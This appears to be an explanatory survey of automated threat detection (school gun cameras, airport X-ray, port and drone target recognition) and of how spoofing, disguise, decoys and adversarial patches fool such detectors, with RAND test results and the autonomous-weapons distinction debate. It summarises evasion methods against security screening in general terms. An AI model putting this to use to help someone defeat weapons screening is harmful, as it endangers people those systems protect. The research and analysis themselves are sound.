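# Fooling automated threat detection: spoofing, disguise and superficial cues

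## What an appearance-based detector sees and reports

Automated threat detection uses sensors and software to pick out weapons, dangerous objects and hostile vehicles, so that nobody has to watch every camera feed or search every bag. Schools use it on security cameras, airports on X-ray machines, ports on shore cameras and armies on attack drones. The usual system is an appearance-based detector, which gives an object a label such as "gun" or "military truck" based on its look or sensor signature. Because the label depends on appearance, changing an object's appearance may change its label. Spoofing is deliberately altering what a sensor receives so that the detector gives the wrong label.

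Critics argue that appearance-based detectors are bound to be fooled by superficial cues because they classify by appearance and have no model of danger or intent. Defenders see these failures as ordinary engineering faults that better data, extra sensors and human review can reduce. Both positions depend on what the detector outputs.

### From a camera frame to an alert

*A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (Qi, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete gun-detection system built around a cheap camera with its own processor. The software first checks whether anything in the picture is moving, to keep static scenery from triggering alarms. If something moves, a neural network called an object detector processes a smaller copy of the frame. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) explains how YOLO ("you only look once"), a common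 family of detectors, does this. The network divides the frame into a grid, each cell predicts a fixed number of rectangles with a confidence score for each, and a clean-up step removes the lower-scoring of any overlapping rectangles. The output is a short list of detections, each with a class name, four numbers that define a rectangle, and a score between 0 and 1.

The system then drops any box that scores below a threshold that the developer or operator chooses. In the system of Qi and colleagues, a surviving "gun" box starts a tracker, and a small second network repeatedly classifies the cropped patch as the object moves. If that network returns "gun" more than three times, the camera sends the crop, a snapshot of the scene, the time and the box position to a server. A larger network there checks the crop again, and the server alerts staff by email, text message or phone. Most of these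 extra stages exist to cut false alarms, which are the reason the designers still call gun detection an open problem.

Systems differ in what happens after an alert. Omnilert, a company that sells gun detection to schools and businesses, sends still images and a video clip to a reviewer, who can then lock doors, warn everyone in the building and notify the police with one click. With airport software from Smiths Detection (2026), officers view only the bags that raise an alarm, so if the software misses something, no officer routinely looks at the image. This practice is new. The European Civil Aviation Conference's list of approved systems, updated in July, has two entries, the older from January 2026 (ECAC, 2026). On Ukrainian attack drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, a human operator makes the final decision on the target, and the software then stays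 locked on and can complete the attack after the radio link is lost.

### What the label means

The class names come from people. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) describes a project funded by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The team filled bags with clothes, electronics and real prohibited items and collected 13,786 X-ray images. Human labellers drew a tight box around each prohibited item and gave it one of four names: firearm, sharp, blunt, or liquid, aerosol and gel. The whole effort took more than 400 working hours. Training adjusts the network's weights until its boxes and names match the labellers'. Qi and colleagues did the same with about 52,000 gun pictures, many from an online database of firearms in films, and about 155,000 pictures without guns, including pictures of objects that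 their own cameras had wrongly flagged.

The network can output only the names on its list, so it labels a hammer "blunt" whether the bag belongs to a carpenter or an attacker. The TSA decided that hammers are dangerous on aircraft. Nothing in the procedure stops a network from relying on a superficial cue, which is a feature that went with the label in the training data but does not make something a threat.

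The score next to a label such as "gun" measures how strongly the network favours that label, but a high score can be mistaken for a high level of danger. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake in the software of a drone-warning system that merges several sensors. Three detectors, run on background noise, all gave the label "no drone", but the software treated their confidence in that label as evidence of a drone and produced a threat score of 0.68. The developers corrected this by adding a separate term for the probability that a drone was present.

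### Images and other signatures

Visual gun detection works on ordinary video. Omnilert's product first locates a person and then a firearm near the body. It then follows the object over several frames to check that it is in the person's hand and moves as a gun would.

X-ray scanners also produce images, but these contain some information about material. The machine that Liang and colleagues used measures X-rays at a high and a low energy, estimates the effective atomic number of objects in the beam, and colours metal blue and organic matter orange. Airport body scanners show the officer much less. The TSA's software marks an area on a generic outline of a person, or shows "OK" if there is no alarm.

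Evolv Express, the best-known walk-through scanner in American schools and stadiums, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects, as Ferguson (2024) explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the manufacturer. Although the scanner does not analyze images, these properties still count as appearance here because harmless objects can share them with weapons. The FTC's complaint alleged that the scanners flagged laptops, binders and water bottles.

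Port operators worry about uncrewed surface vessels, which can carry a warhead into a ship or a quay. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) describes two sensors used to detect them. A shore camera with a trained detector supplies the class of vessel ("fishing", "sailing", "cargo"), while radar supplies speed and course but no type. Reifschneider trained three open-source detectors as stand-ins for the commercial ones, using 25,262 images, only 261 of which were in the attack-craft class. Even so, the detectors found 91–96% of undisguised attack craft in the test images and gave 84–96% the correct class.

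Target recognition on drones uses visual and thermal images, and the Ukrainian ministry's training platform holds 5 million annotated battlefield frames. *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) lists classes that include infantry, tanks, artillery, cars and minivans. A label such as "car" or "minivan" does not show whether the vehicle is carrying ammunition or a family.

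### Object, capability and intent

A detector's label identifies an object, but it doesn't show whether the object can do harm or what the person carrying it intends to do. A detector may apply the label "gun" to a starter pistol at a running track, a rifle at a cadet drill and a school police officer's sidearm, although these differ in the harm they can do and none of the people carrying them is attacking anyone.

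Engineers who build defences against drones separate identifying a target from judging its intent, at least in published designs. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, list the steps of such a defence, from prevention and detection to later analysis, with "classification and identification" as one step and "designation of intent" as the next. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) likewise uses one module to estimate an aircraft's type and another to estimate whether it is attacking. The second module combines the type estimate with the geometry of the encounter. Capability is represented by a lookup that assigns each type to one of three threat levels, based on its known weapons and usual role.

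Gun-detection vendors are less consistent. Omnilert writes that its product goes beyond recognizing objects and assesses threats by checking how a person holds a gun. Elsewhere, it describes reading intent as a human strength and lists starter pistols, toy guns and play rehearsals as cases for a person to judge. The second account is more accurate, because posture is just another visible feature, and an actor in a rehearsal holds a prop gun the way a gunman would.

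Two different failures follow. A recognition error occurs when the detector misidentifies something the image shows. A common example is a mobile phone labelled "gun", which *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats as one of the standard difficulties of security footage. An information gap exists when the image does not contain the fact that decides whether there is a threat. In the case of the officer's sidearm, the picture is sharp and the detector labels the gun correctly, but the image does not show that the officer is on duty.

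The difference matters in practice because engineering can reduce recognition errors. In the real robbery and shooting footage that Yellapragada and colleagues collected, handguns averaged 16 pixels in size. Five detectors trained on staged scenes from other cameras scored between 3.7 and 11.7 out of 100 on this footage, using a measure that penalizes both missed guns and false detections. Training on footage of the same kind raised the scores to between 43 and 57. Such training cannot make an image show who is on duty, but an extra sensor or a duty roster might supply that information. Information gaps therefore depend on the sensor and what it records. For example, a replica pistol that looks the same as a real one on any camera may look quite different under X-rays.

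### Four ways to go wrong

A look-alike false alarm is an alert triggered by a harmless object or posture that nobody intended to be deceptive. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) found that one fire detector's worst false alarms came from a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom.

Spoofing covers the other three, which are hiding, disguise and decoys. Hiding makes a detector miss a real threat, so no box appears around it. Disguise makes a real threat register as something harmless, so a box appears with a label that is either wrong or true but irrelevant. Reifschneider separates these two because they leave different traces. A hidden boat still shows up on radar, and a radar contact with no matching camera detection is suspicious, whereas a boat labeled "fishing" produces no such mismatch. A decoy is a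 harmless object deliberately made to register as a threat or target, such as a dummy tank that draws fire.

These failures do not correspond exactly to the two causes. A printed pattern that makes a detector miss a boat produces a recognition error, because the boat is in plain view. A genuine fishing boat with explosives below deck creates an information gap, and a human lookout with binoculars would do no better. Distance, blur and bad light also cause detectors to miss threats that nobody has tried to conceal.

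### Rare threats and the choice of threshold

Even an accurate detector that nobody is trying to fool can raise far more false alarms than real ones if weapons are rare. Suppose a site has 10,000 entries a day, and one person brings a weapon every 100 days. If the detector catches 95% of weapons and has a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless entries that set off an alert) of 0.1%, it will raise about 10 false alarms a day. Over 100 days, that is about 1,000 false alarms against an expected 0.95 real detections, so about one alert in 1,050 is real.

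That fraction is the detector's precision, the share of alerts that are correct. With *p* for the share of entries that involve a weapon, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is one in a million, so precision depends almost entirely on *f*. Perfect detection would raise precision only to about one in 1,000. A tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to about one in 106 and still leave roughly one false alarm a day.

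For the same reason, precision in a laboratory test is a poor guide to precision at a door. The best classifier of Qi and colleagues reached 96% precision on a test set of 998 gun images and 980 others, so about half the pictures showed a gun. Systems in real use can also process far more images. ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, analyses over three billion a day, according to Intel. At that volume, one false alarm per hundred million images would mean 30 a day.

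An operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector will then miss more real threats. Sandireddy measured this tradeoff on 4,306 images, some with fire or smoke and some without. Raising the threshold of one small YOLO detector from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced false alarms from 2.4% to 0.7% of the harmless images, but increased misses from 4.3% to 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke. If the weapon detector at the imaginary site changed in similar proportions, daily false alarms would fall from 10 to about 3 and about one alert in 370 would be real, but the detector would miss nearly one weapon in five instead of one in twenty.

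Conversely, reducing misses increases false alarms. With misses held to 1%, the same fire detector gave false alarms on 9.2% of harmless images. Omnilert says that visual gun detectors tend to accept more false alarms to avoid misses, because missing a firearm is worse than reviewing a harmless image. According to the FTC complaint, school officials raised the sensitivity of an Evolv scanner after it reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student, and the change resulted in a 50% false-alarm rate.

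A threshold also does not carry over from one detector to another. At a threshold of 0.5, the first fire detector missed 17.3% of real images and a second missed 8.4%, because the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Sandireddy shows that an operator can use labelled examples to choose a threshold that meets a target miss rate on average, provided that new images resemble the labelled ones. Lowering the threshold cannot fix every miss. The first detector produced no box at all for the real fires and smoke plumes with the lowest scores, even at a threshold of 0.001, and a person hiding a weapon is trying to achieve the same result.

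## The case that appearance cannot reveal a threat

Critics of automated threat detection regard cases such as the officer's sidearm as typical. They argue that no amount of training can make an appearance-based detector reliable, because the facts that make something a threat often leave no visible trace. They developed this argument mostly in a debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision at that moment. The main question was whether a robot could obey the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that soldiers may attack only combatants and military objects. The rule also protects combatants who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight.

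### What a machine would have to know

The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argued that robots lack three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants. The first is adequate sensors, since theirs can establish that something is a human but not much else. The second is a definition of a civilian that programmers could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The third is the common-sense reasoning and battlefield awareness that soldiers use to judge individual cases. Sharkey's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it picks up a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly radars, and dives on the radar if it finds no match. Even if it identifies the radar correctly, it cannot tell whether the radar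 stands on an anti-aircraft post or on the roof of a school.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello argued in a 2012 book chapter that where some of the people present are not combatants, someone has to work out who is, and that "this frequently requires the attribution of intention". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes the chapter and adopts its further argument that people predict what others will do partly by consulting their own feelings, which a machine without feelings cannot do. Guarini and Bello drew a more cautious conclusion than many who cite them. Wood (2026), defending autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that they warned against optimism about robots among civilians only "until much more progress is made".

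In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) told a United Nations meeting of experts that military rules never state all the conditions for applying them. Soldiers fill the gap with situational awareness, their understanding of the particular circumstances. She argued that a machine needs the conditions specified in advance. She borrowed the computer scientist David Parnas's distinction between software that carries out its specification correctly and software that can assess whether the specification fits the situation. Simulated tests can establish that software follows its specification, but they can never assure that it will make this assessment reliably in real use. Combat makes this worse because opponents often work hard to discover and defeat any assumption about how they will behave.

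Part of this argument is out of date. Sharkey compared a program to a knitting pattern, in which someone must write down every step, and thought that limited visual discrimination in narrow settings might come within fifty years. Detectors on Ukrainian drones already distinguish infantry from tanks and minivans, using a network that learned from labelled pictures rather than written definitions.

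Learning from examples does not solve the problem of identifying civilians, though. A labeller marking the civilians in a photograph of men without uniforms has only the photograph to go on. If the labels came instead from a later record of who opened fire, the network would learn how often men with a given appearance did so. That is useful, but the network still could not learn which of two men who look the same is about to open fire.

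### The argument in steps

Put together, these points make an argument that applies to a school camera as much as to a weapon:

1. Whether something is a threat depends on what it can do, on the circumstances and on what somebody intends.
2. The same appearance can go with different capabilities, circumstances and intentions.
3. A detector that receives only the appearance has no basis for treating two identical appearances differently.
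4. An opponent can choose an appearance, and has every reason to choose one that harmless people or objects share.
5. An opponent who can do this and keep the means of attack will therefore beat the detector, unless it also raises the alarm at the harmless people or objects.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. If threats resembled harmless things only by accident, the overlap might be small enough to ignore. This is the case in fire detection, where some fires are hard to tell from fog or a warm lamp but do not adapt to the detector. Armed opponents adapt, and can keep doing so after the developers finish testing.

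This step is also the most open to challenge. A rifle needs a barrel and a tank needs armour and a gun, so an opponent can't choose just any appearance, and a good disguise may reduce speed or firepower, or take time. The critics' conclusion holds in full only where an opponent can copy an appearance without much sacrifice. How often that happens is a factual question that the argument doesn't settle.

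### Pairs that look alike

A replica pistol and a real one differ in capability. This pair is the easiest for defenders of automated detection to handle, because the difference is physical and a sensor other than a camera may pick it up.

A fishing boat carrying explosives differs from the same boat without them in what it can do. To tell them apart, a port would need to know the cargo, or who was aboard and why, and the outside of the boat shows neither. A later section describes tests on disguised boats.

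A soldier who is attacking and one who is giving up may carry the same rifle and wear the same uniform but differ in intent. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) gives two reasons why robots will struggle to recognise surrender. They cannot easily build an accurate model of the world from their sensors, and the signals that people use to surrender depend on context. The first problem causes recognition errors. The second can leave a robot without the information it needs to interpret a signal, if its sensors do not record the context.

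Human Rights Watch describes a harder variant, in which a robot sentry shoots an intruder, who falls. The intruder may only have been knocked over, may be faking an injury, may be lightly wounded and easy to capture, or may be hurt too badly to pose any danger. All four could look much the same for at least a few seconds, and the sentry has to decide whether to fire again.

### The lowest possible error

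The error caused by overlapping appearances can be calculated. Let *x* be everything the sensor records about a case, *P*(*x*) the share of threats that produce *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the share of harmless cases that do. A classifier is any rule that sorts recordings into "threat" and "harmless". If *A* is the set of recordings it labels "threat", then *P*(*A*) is its detection rate and *Q*(*A*) is its false-alarm rate.

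Suppose threats and harmless cases are equally common. Statisticians call this equal priors, a prior being the probability of a threat before anyone looks at the recording. The classifier errs when it misses a threat or flags a harmless case, so

error = ½(1 − *P*(*A*)) + ½*Q*(*A*) = ½(1 − [*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)]).

The designer controls only the choice of *A*. The largest value that *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) can reach, over all possible choices, is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or TV. It is 0 if threats and harmless cases produce every recording equally often, and 1 if they have no recording in common. The best choice is to label a recording "threat" whenever *P*(*x*) is greater than *Q*(*x*), which gives

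lowest possible error = ½(1 − TV).

This formula does not include the size of the network or the amount of training data. When TV is 0, the best classifier does no better than a coin toss.

Suppose there are 100 threats and 100 harmless cases. Fifty of the threats copy the appearances of the harmless cases in the same proportions. The other 50 look like no harmless case, so a classifier can flag them without a false alarm. Each of the remaining appearances belongs to a harmless case twice as often as to a threat, so the best guess is always "harmless", and the classifier misses the 50 copies. It makes 50 errors in 200 cases, or 25%. TV here is 0.5, and ½(1 − 0.5) gives the same 25%. Flagging everything would catch the copies but raise 100 false alarms, so the classifier would be wrong half the time.

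Equal priors are unrealistic for a school or an airport, where almost everyone is harmless. With rare threats, a detector that never raises an alarm has a tiny error rate, so the overall rate stops being informative. The same reasoning gives a limit that does not depend on how common threats are:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV.

The imaginary site from the previous section had 10,000 entries a day and a detector that caught 95% of weapons at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If half the people bringing weapons could copy a harmless appearance perfectly, no detector could catch more than about 50% of weapons at that false-alarm rate. To get back to 95%, it would have to flag 90% of harmless entries, or about 9,000 people a day.

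The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV, because the appearances in a test must differ by at least the detector's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. Sandireddy's fire detector, at its lower threshold, found 95.7% of the images with fire or smoke and gave false alarms on 2.4% of the others, so TV for those images was at least about 0.93, ignoring sampling error. A weapon detector might reach a similar figure on a test in which nobody tried to disguise anything. That would be good evidence about careless attackers but weak evidence about careful ones, who change *P*.

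Rules can change these distributions too. The law of war requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack, and those who cannot do so must at least carry their arms openly. Wood treats this duty as the counterpart of the attacker's duty to tell fighters and civilians apart. Fighters who obey it keep TV high, while those who dress as civilians and conceal their weapons lower it.

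### Would a machine that understood intentions do better?

The bound concerns information gaps and does not show how well present detectors read images. A detector can do far worse than the bound, as detectors trained on staged scenes did when Yellapragada and colleagues ran them on real robbery footage. The critics often confuse missing information with poor recognition, and some of their best-known examples are recognition errors that better machines could avoid.

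In one such example, from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after her two children and yells at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would understand her fear and the children's game, whereas an autonomous weapon "might see only a person running toward it and two armed individuals". But a machine with a camera and a microphone can record most of the evidence the soldier relies on, including the children's size, the way they play and the mother's words. If it opens fire, it has failed to interpret that evidence, and the bound does not imply that it must fail.

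Guarini and Bello argue that a system without emotions cannot predict people's actions from its own emotional states. That seems right, but it rules out only one method of prediction. Such a system might instead learn from many observed cases how frightened parents or ambushing soldiers tend to move and speak.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, and many researchers have tried to build it into machines. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that robots must infer the beliefs and intentions even of the people they work with to behave ethically, and uses a deliberately simple task to show how much this requires. By 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, had a project to identify hostile people in cities before troops met them. It combined drones and other sensors with human psychology,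 according to Route Fifty's *Can autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019). *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems* (2025), an editorial in a robotics journal, treats the subject as a continuing field of research. The claim that machines cannot reason about intentions was therefore about the technology of its time, and critics should not rely on it.

The information argument still holds despite this progress. A program that infers intent from a recording is still a rule that turns *x* into a label, so the bound applies to it. If an attacker and a harmless visitor look identical on camera, the program will give both the same label, however well it models human motives. To tell them apart, it needs other information, such as who the person is or what happened a minute earlier.

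The argument also applies to people, because a guard who sees only the picture faces the same lower limit as the software. Wood argues that in wars where fighters wear no uniform, human soldiers also find it practically impossible to tell fighters from civilians when no fighting is going on. Even opponents of robot weapons have seen the difficulty. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), raises the question of why limits that excuse a human should not excuse a machine. Critics can reply that a soldier on the spot is seldom confined to a picture and can shout a question, wait, or remember that the building on the corner is a school. This is a good reason to want a person at the scene, but a much weaker reason to want one in front of a monitor, looking at the image that the detector has already processed.

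The argument applies to any kind of signal, not only visual appearance. In the formula, *x* could be a radar track, a way of walking or a list of phone calls. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli military system that ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. According to reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, it uses phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. Families who have fled fighting also change residence often. Adding a signal never lowers TV, and it raises TV if the signal separates cases that the others do not. How much the signal helps against an adversary depends on how hard it is to copy together with the others.

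### Making intent visible

Wood answers the case of the surrendering soldier differently. Under the law of war, soldiers must clearly express an intention to surrender to be protected, and the other side has no duty to guess at unexpressed intentions. Recognised signals include showing a white flag, offering aloud to surrender, and laying down arms and raising one's hands. These signals are more than a change of appearance, because they are or accompany acts that remove the soldier's ability to fight. Wood writes that machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and that some South Korean sentry guns reportedly do so already.

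This is a strong reply to the claim that distinction always requires mind-reading. A convention of this kind is meant to make two intentions look different, and when both sides follow it, TV is high. The convention does less for a soldier who tries to surrender out of the sensor's view, or for a wounded man who can't signal at all. Wood answers, in the case of the wounded, that the legal standard for attackers depends on the information reasonably available to them, so it is lower for a pilot than for an infantryman in the trench. That may settle whether the attacker broke the law, but it doesn't make the wounded man any safer.

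For fighters without uniforms, Wood proposes looking at conduct. A weapon would hold its fire until a person used arms in a way that made them a lawful target, for example by pointing them at friendly troops. Detecting arms and where they point is a task for object recognition. Wood accepts that this approach would miss many fighters, because lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who lay bombs can all take part in the fighting without looking as if they do. A cautious weapon would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence, to avoid killing the wrong people.

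Schools and airports would find this solution harder to use. They buy detectors to warn them before anyone aims a gun, when an attacker may still be behaving like everyone else.

### Detectors that are only meant to find guns

A developer might reply that a gun detector is only supposed to report that a gun is present, and a person then decides what to do about it. On this view, detecting the officer's sidearm is a success.

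The reply is right about detecting guns. "Gun" is a physical category, and a gun in plain view seldom looks exactly like a phone or an umbrella, so the bound for that task can be very low. The detector still lacks the information to identify good replicas and guns that the sensor cannot register, but it does not have to judge intent.

For similar reasons, the critics' argument does not apply to some weapons. Wood notes that in a war between regular armies, the main task is often to decide whether an object is a tank, a fighter jet or a bunker, and such an object is usually a lawful target whatever its crew is thinking. Mistakes still occur, since some anti-tank weapons search for acoustic or seismic signatures that heavy construction machinery can share. Suchman excluded from her criticism defensive systems that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming uncrewed device. Wood and colleagues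 note more generally that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another.

So the argument from intent applies only when someone treats the detector's label as an answer to a larger question. Sharkey's paper cites a warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who give a routine a name such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling the routine "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. A detector whose output is named "gun" passes this test fairly well, because anyone can compare its boxes with the objects in the picture. Naming the same output "threat" or "hostile" adds a claim about capability and intent, which the sensor did not measure.

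The response to an alert can have the same effect without any change of name. If a school's doors locked automatically whenever the detector applied the label "gun", the school would lock down for the cadet drill and for the starter pistol on sports day, even though the detector had been right both times.

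## The case that the weaknesses are manageable

Supporters of automated threat detection make two arguments, neither of which requires a detector that understands intent. Vendors and their customers say the detector is only a filter and people supply the judgement. For example, a school need not lock its doors over a starter pistol if somebody looks at the picture first. Engineers say most errors are ordinary faults, which better data, retraining and more sensors will reduce.

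### Better data and faster retraining

Omnilert attributes accurate gun detection to training data more than to network design. The company trains on real footage instead of synthetic or green-screen images, and says it can adapt its detector to new weapons and settings without rebuilding it. Results from Yellapragada and colleagues support the general idea, since their detectors did far better on real robbery footage after training on footage of the same kind.

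Ukraine applies this idea to target recognition. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* says that the ministry regularly updates its annotated battlefield frames, mostly from its DELTA combat system, and that a detector trained on them identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says such software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. It adds that the models need continuous new battlefield data because opponents keep refining their methods.

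Retraining therefore has to be fast. In a 2022 study for the US Department of Defense, researchers at the American research organisation RAND compared the problem to the contest over radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. The advantage went to whoever noticed a failure and replaced the equipment sooner. The researchers estimated that a fix for a detector takes days to weeks to develop and hours to distribute, but that the time needed to notice an attack depends on luck and how often people make spot checks.

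The weak point is noticing when a system has missed a gun. Each false alarm produces a picture and a reviewer's verdict, and Omnilert uses dismissed alerts to improve its system. There is no such record of a missed gun unless someone later reviews the footage, so ordinary use provides many examples of false alarms but very few of people successfully hiding guns.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested what happens when the attacker and the detector both keep learning. They computed an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a particular kind of detector fail, against a YOLO detector that finds people. They then retrained the detector on images containing the patch, computed a new patch against it, and repeated this for up to five rounds. Retraining made the detector more resistant to the original patches,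 and its score on ordinary images stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in the simplest version of the experiment, later patches did much more damage on average than the first ones. Detectors trained only on the newest patches also lost some resistance to older ones, until the team put the old patches back into the training set.

Bayer and colleagues concluded that this kind of retraining is not enough by itself. A likely reason, given in *IPG* (2025), is that a detector may become robust only to the patches it saw in training. However, the Bayer experiment favored the attacker, who had full access to every new version of the detector, which few real attackers would have.

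### RAND's experiments

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND, 2022) examines how much such attacks would matter in a war. In its scenario, one side tries to hide a valuable vehicle while the other searches for it using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Software analyses the data and people review what it finds.

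The team began with a simple test, using a small network that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, with 73% accuracy. A white-box attack, made with full knowledge of the model, reduced its accuracy to 8%. A black-box attack, made without access to the model, reduced it to 18%, even though the attackers had to assemble their own training images and guessed the network's design incorrectly. Random guessing would score 10%, so even the black-box attack left the network almost useless.

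The defences the team tried were disappointing. Splitting the training data to keep models in reserve produced weaker models, which scored only 10–12% under the black-box attack. Scrambling the pixels before analysis weakened the attacks but cut ordinary accuracy by 20%.

These attacks altered every pixel of a digital image, which is impossible with a real vehicle. So the team drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it, with and without printed patches in the scene. When the researchers inserted the patches digitally into the images used to train the detectors, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches had much less effect. At 100 feet they made detectors split the Jeep into two objects, but above roughly that height the camera could not resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared.

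*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the same trials and called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". That claim is too strong, given the low-altitude footage. The evidence is also thin, since the trials covered one vehicle in 22 video sequences and some evaluations were only qualitative. None of the detectors was state of the art, and one often labelled the Jeep a building when no patch was present.

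Zhang and colleagues extrapolated from the trials that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to fool distant surveillance aircraft. They also calculated that a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would still allow one correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough to track a vehicle. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They probably aren't, because one frame looks much like the next, so a patch that works might keep working for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

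The finding about altitude is weak evidence of how patches would affect a camera in a school corridor or a drone in the last moments of an attack. However, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports later tests in which patches lost much of their effect within nine metres.

For radar, the RAND team used a simulation. A detector that located and identified ten types of military vehicle scored 57 out of 100. When the team added the computed glare of small reflectors to the vehicles, the score fell to 32, and retraining on such images raised it to 56. This is the study's best evidence for retraining, but the simulated attacker did not get to adapt to the retrained detector. The team expected that large enough reflectors could obscure a whole scene, but did not test them. It also pointed out that a bright spot on a radar image attracts attention, so the searching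 side might send a camera for a closer look.

In their work on intercepted speech, Zhang and colleagues compared a computed attack with crude ways of spoiling a recording. Software that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on clean clips and 70% under the computed attack. Three crude methods, including added static, reduced the figure to 75%, 56% and 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the computed attack, because the team took a technique for fooling transcription software and used it against speaker identification. Still, the attack required full knowledge of the model and failed when the audio was sent by radio. The team acknowledged that newer attacks on speech systems needed less knowledge of the model and might soon matter in practice.

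Zhang and colleagues did not test combinations of sensors, but they reasoned that a printed patch would not fool radar. They then examined a case in which several sensors had failed together. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although it carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. They recommended software that keeps a continuous record of each object even when its label changes.

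### Why the team discounted hiding attacks

Despite the toy results, Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker has to know the detector or build a good imitation of it, and the attack has to work from distances and angles that the defender chooses. Ordinary concealment is also usually cheaper. Hartnett and colleagues point out that a printed pattern might make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, but so would covering the sign with a plastic sheet or knocking it down.

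In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using computed attacks of this type to evade detection. Simpler changes are more practical for intruders. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) suggests that published research may give another impression because a university laboratory can show that an attack works, whereas a good defence has to function inside a maintained product.

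This conclusion should reassure a defence ministry deciding whether AI makes camouflage a worse problem than before. It is less reassuring about whether detectors can be fooled, because if ordinary camouflage hides a vehicle more cheaply than a computed pattern, the detector still misses the vehicle. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) likewise finds that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

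The study's largest gap is decoys, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work, partly because their sponsor preferred to concentrate on hiding. Using decoys requires no knowledge of neural networks, and in the study's scenario every false detection takes up a human reviewer's time. They noted that enough decoys could force the searching side to ignore its software, although each decoy would also give that side an example for retraining. They also excluded attacks through computer networks, used simple models, and warned that success rates would differ for other systems.

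RAND Europe returned to the subject in *Implications of Adversarial AI on strategic stability* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office. Like Zhang and colleagues in the earlier work, RAND Europe thinks the danger may become serious only in the longer term. But it argues that AI is easier to attack than to defend, which favours aggressors, whereas Zhang and colleagues thought the attacks they studied were hard to carry out and easy to counter once noticed.

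Much of the disagreement comes from differences in scope. RAND Europe includes data tampering and information theft, and it considers what governments believe as well as what attackers can do. A state whose AI looks vulnerable may be less able to deter its enemies, and a state that mistakes a malfunction for an attack may escalate. RAND Europe drew on published research, interviews, an expert workshop and five imagined attacks, but it took no new measurements to compare with the desert trials.

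### The detector as a filter

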